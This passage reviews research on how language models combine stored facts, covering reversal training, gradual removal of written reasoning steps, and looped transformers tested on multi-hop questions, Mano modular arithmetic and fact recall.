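Most of this improvement probably comes from storing more answers. Training on descriptions of other celebrities in both orders had not taught the model to reverse the remaining facts. It succeeded when the training text could include the reversed sentences. To find out whether the model also learned a general skill, researchers would have to add conclusions to the training text for some facts and test the model on the others.

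The articles about categories are a partial exception. Ordinary fine-tuning on them gave above-chance accuracy on reversals, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from other facts. A model trained on text saying that eagles have wings may more easily infer that eagles are birds, even if the text states the relation only as "birds include eagles". All the tests were multiple choice and used a single model, so they may overstate how well a model could produce the answers without being given options.

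Storing answers is practical for classification but not for comparison. For 100,000 people, one extra sentence per person could state whether that person was born in an even month, but comparing the majors of every pair would take about 5 billion sentences (100,000 × 99,999 / 2). The added sentences would have to teach the model a rule it could apply to other pairs. Chan and colleagues' comparisons of countries taught a rule that worked for new pairs of familiar countries, and the grokking experiments suggest that learning such a rule depends partly on having enough derived facts for each basic one.

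### Removing the written steps gradually

Another approach is to let a model write its intermediate steps at first, then train it to answer without them. Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed removing the steps a few tokens at a time, and used this method to teach models to multiply without writing out the steps. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues investigated when the approach succeeds.

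One of their tasks was a counter that adds each input to a running total and keeps the remainder after division by n. Suppose n is 5, the counter starts at 0 and the inputs are 3, 4 and 2. The counter moves to 3, then to 2 (the remainder when 7 is divided by 5), and then to 4. At the start of training, the model writes all three values, "3, 2, 4". Later it writes "2, 4", and finally only "4".

The real sequences had 15 to 25 inputs. Even with n = 5, about 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences of 25 inputs are possible, so a model that answers new ones correctly must have learned a procedure, though it may not be the one it used when writing the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues found that four-layer networks could learn to answer directly, and that for a given number of weights, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones. This suggests the network combines many inputs in parallel instead of carrying out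 one written step per layer.

These shortcuts can be less reliable. As the model dropped more steps, its accuracy often fell on sequences sampled differently from those in training, such as ones with unusually high or low sums. The paper also cites earlier work in which models that had dropped their written steps relied too heavily on particular patterns. The skill this method teaches may therefore work on a narrower range of inputs than the written version.

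The researchers proved that the written steps make it easier to learn the task of saying whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. Learning this task from the answers alone is computationally hard, but a simplified one-layer network can learn it with written steps and then learn to answer without them.

Tsilivis and colleagues did not test stored facts, since the inputs were always in the prompt. The closest evidence comes from the biography experiments, where mixed hint training barely improved direct answers. A gradual version would first drop "Communications" from the hint "Communications; Music", leaving the model only one unstated major to use, and then drop "Music" too. The counter experiments give some reason to try this, but they also suggest that a fixed mixture of long and short written solutions may be enough, which makes the failure of mixed hints harder to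 explain.

### How a looped model works

An ordinary transformer sends each token's numbers through its layers once. A looped model sends the output of the last layer back to the first and repeats the process before it produces a token. If M stands for the whole stack of layers and h(0) for the numbers that represent the input tokens, then

h(r) = M(h(r − 1)) for r = 1, 2, …, R,

and the model makes its prediction from h(R). A stack of four layers looped six times does as much computation as 24 separate layers but has only four layers' worth of weights.

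Unlike an ordinary model, a looped model runs through its layers again, so a name recalled too late in one loop can still reach the lower layers that may hold the next fact.

When a model writes down a recalled name, the name also returns to the first layer, but as a token like any other input. Looping returns the network's activations instead, so training still has to make the name usable by the lower layers.

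Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using Wang and colleagues' two-hop set-up and again keeping some facts out of all the training questions. A four-layer network applied once never learned to combine these held-out facts, and neither did an ordinary network with eight separate layers. The four-layer network did learn to combine them when it was looped, taking about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops and about 2,000 with four.

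This is the clearest evidence that changing the architecture can give a model a general skill, because the model had seen the held-out facts only as plain statements. It learned the skill through grokking, long after it had learned to combine familiar facts in new ways.

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on progressively longer chains of facts about 200 entities. A model that always used eight loops in training learned chains of up to 16 facts, and could follow chains of up to 24 with extra loops at test time. One model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four-hop questions, but fewer than 8,000 for each additional hop, up to 22.

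Adding loops eventually made the answers worse, a problem the researchers call overthinking. The model's preference for the correct answer rose over the first loops, peaked and then declined. The peak was lower for longer chains, so adding loops could not enable the model to handle ever longer chains.

### Ouro: the same storage, better manipulation

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied looping to ordinary text at a much larger scale in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens, using up to four loops. On most benchmarks, the Ouro models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The ordinary models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. The researchers therefore also ran controlled experiments on small networks.

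The first experiment measured how much networks could store. Researchers trained networks with 1 to 40 million weights on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, then used the networks' predictions to calculate how much they had memorised. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information. Networks with one loop and with four loops both stored about 2 bits per weight, because facts are stored in the weights and looping doesn't add any. A network with 10 million weights could therefore hold roughly 20 million bits with either number of loops.

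#### A worked Mano expression

To measure manipulation, Zhu and colleagues used a task called Mano. Allen-Zhu designed it for Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025). The model reads an arithmetic expression and must give the result modulo 23, meaning the remainder after division by 23, without writing any steps. Each operator comes before the two things it applies to. For example,

+ × 5 7 − 3 9

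means (5 × 7) + (3 − 9). The steps are:

1. 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 12 after division by 23.
2. 3 − 9 = −6, which is the same as 17 modulo 23.
3. 12 + 17 = 29, which leaves 6.

This expression has three operations, and the answer is 6. The model can do the first two operations at the same time, but it needs both results for the third. The stored facts are the entries in three 23 × 23 tables, one each for addition, subtraction and multiplication.

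Zhu and colleagues trained networks on expressions of every length up to a maximum and tested them on expressions of that maximum length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A random guess is right about 4% of the time.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
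| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The last four networks do the same amount of computation for each token. At 24 operations, two layers looped six times scored 78.0%, more than twice the score of 12 separate layers, with a sixth as many layers to store, so extra computation alone can't explain the improvement. At ten operations, the 12 separate layers did almost as well as the looped networks, so looping helps mainly with long expressions. Each score is the best of three training runs, which makes small differences between scores unreliable.

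They suggest that sharing layers makes the task easier to learn because a long expression requires the same kinds of lookup repeatedly. Separate layers may each have to learn the tables, while a looped network can learn them once and use them in every loop.

Like looping, adding "Canon layers" to the network helps. These small additions mix each token's numbers with those of a few nearby tokens. In Allen-Zhu's tests, they increased the length of Mano expressions that a transformer could handle by about 30%. But when he trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text, they all failed simple two-hop questions about birth years, even with the facts in the prompt. So an improvement on Mano doesn't ensure that a model of that size will combine facts after ordinary pretraining.

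#### Three-hop questions and ordinary benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues also used Yao and colleagues' questions about invented people, which require more stored facts than Mano. They trained a six-layer network on 20,000 to 200,000 of the 800,000 possible three-hop questions. More loops reduced the number of questions the network needed to reach perfect accuracy, and also sped up learning when it trained on 120,000 questions.

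It is less clear how looping compares with adding layers. A network with 24 separate layers does as much computation as six layers looped four times, and the looped network learned faster. But with 100,000 questions, the six layers looped twice did worse than the 24-layer network. With 120,000 questions, the 24-layer network did not do significantly better than the six layers without loops. The researchers suspect that this result was due to chance or poor tuning, so the experiment may underestimate how much extra layers can help.

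An Ouro model scored 31.0% on the MMLU exam's elementary mathematics questions after one loop and 79.1% after four. Its score on global facts rose by only 8.3% of its one-loop value. This fits the idea that looping helps a model use knowledge more than it helps the model store it. However, the model was trained with up to four loops, so its one-loop scores do not show how well an ordinary model would do.

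#### What the theorem covers

Zhu and colleagues also proved that a one-layer looped network can search a large set of linked facts in few loops. It determines whether a path of links leads from one entity to another when some links are in its weights and others are in the prompt. Once the network has found every path of up to two links, it can join pairs of them to find paths of up to four, then eight, and so on. The number of loops grows with log₂ D, where D is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between connected entities.

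The proof depends on narrow assumptions. The network's width must be twice the number of entities, so a million entities would require two million numbers for each token. Every token can attend to every other, while a language model's tokens can attend only to earlier ones. The network also uses a special threshold operation and receives the links in a convenient format. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain their experimental results.

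### Later tests of looping

Looping also improves performance on Mano in models that aren't transformers. Yu, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, looped Mamba networks, a type of state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. On problems with 24 operations, four layers used once scored 7.5%. The same four looped six times scored 99.35%, while 24 separate layers scored 37.45%.

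Repeating a small stack of layers many times worked better than repeating a large one a few times. Six layers looped four times scored 59.85% and 12 layers looped twice scored 38.40%, although both used the same amount of computation as the four-layer version. This fits the suggestion that sharing weights helps a network learn a repeated operation.

On ordinary text, however, separate layers did better than looped ones. Yu and colleagues trained Mamba networks on 100 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With computation held equal, 24 separate layers reached 16.15, compared with 18.21 for 12 layers looped twice and 19.98 for six layers looped four times. Looping still improved on using the same layers once. Separate layers probably do better because storing many facts and phrases helps a model predict ordinary text, and that takes more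 weights. The models' scores on common reasoning benchmarks were mostly close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about which design reasons better.

#### When a stored fact becomes readable

A looped model can use a fact only if it recalls the fact with enough loops left. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) measured when recall happens. They trained 11-layer networks, looped four or eight times, on biographies and fitted a simple decoder after each loop to read people's attributes from the network's internal numbers. They tested the decoder on people whose biographies the network had learned but who were not used to fit the decoder.

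The table shows how many loops the networks took to reach 95% of their final readability, averaged over five attributes. Fractional loop counts come from interpolating between loops.

| People in the training data | Network with 4 loops | Network with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

Networks that stored more people took longer to recall a fact but ended with almost the same amount of readable information. With 100,000 people and four loops, facts became fully readable only near the end of the computation, which would leave almost no computation for comparing them.

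But a large store of facts doesn't have to cause this delay. The training had rewarded only the prediction after the last loop, so it did not push the network to recall anything sooner. Massoli and colleagues then trained networks to predict correctly after every loop and gave each loop its own output adjustment. In all eight configurations they tried, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop. A looped model trained this way would have several loops left to use a fact, although the researchers did not test whether it could.

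The researchers tested whether recalled entities affect later steps in one of Kohli and colleagues' models, using chains of ten facts. They replaced the part of the model's internal numbers that represented an intermediate entity with the corresponding part from another chain. Depending on the loop, the final answer changed to match the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases. When the replacement represented the same entity, reached through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

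Balesni and colleagues suggest that ordinary models represent a name they are about to write differently from a name they read. In this looped model, though, a recalled entity worked as input to the next step regardless of how the model had reached it. That may not hold for every looped model. Massoli and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues (2026) in which the right intermediate entity was readable but did not match the form the next loop needed.

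### Would looping help a model compare biographical facts?

Mano draws on very little knowledge, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a test of knowledge manipulation. Its three tables have 3 × 23 × 23 = 1,587 entries, or about 7,200 bits if the model stores each one separately. By comparison, the attributes of 100,000 people contain about 4.8 million bits, at 47.6 bits per person. Mano therefore measures how many operations a network can carry out in sequence more than how well it can use a large store of facts.

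Mano's training is also more favourable, because every table entry appears in many questions, while a held-out person's major appears in no question of the tested kind. An ordinary network with 12 layers scored 93.6% on Mano expressions with ten operations. The main biography network also had 12 layers, but it ranked majors at close to chance, a task that takes only two recalls and one comparison. Too little depth is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it failed.

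Kohli and colleagues' experiment is more relevant, because their looped models learned to use facts that had appeared only in plain statements. If the biography models fail because they recall a person's major in a later layer than those that could use it, looping might help them too. But Wang and colleagues' ordinary network learned to compare stored values without looping, so if the biography models failed because they were trained on the questions too late or too briefly, looping might not help.

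No published study seems to have tested a looped model on classifying or comparing biographical facts. Zhu and colleagues used biographies only to measure storage, and Massoli and colleagues only to measure recall. Researchers could test this by training looped and ordinary networks with the same number of weights on the same biographies, fine-tuning both on comparisons of majors, and testing them on held-out people. Including an ordinary network that uses the same amount of computation as the looped one would show whether any improvement came from reusing layers or just from having more of them.
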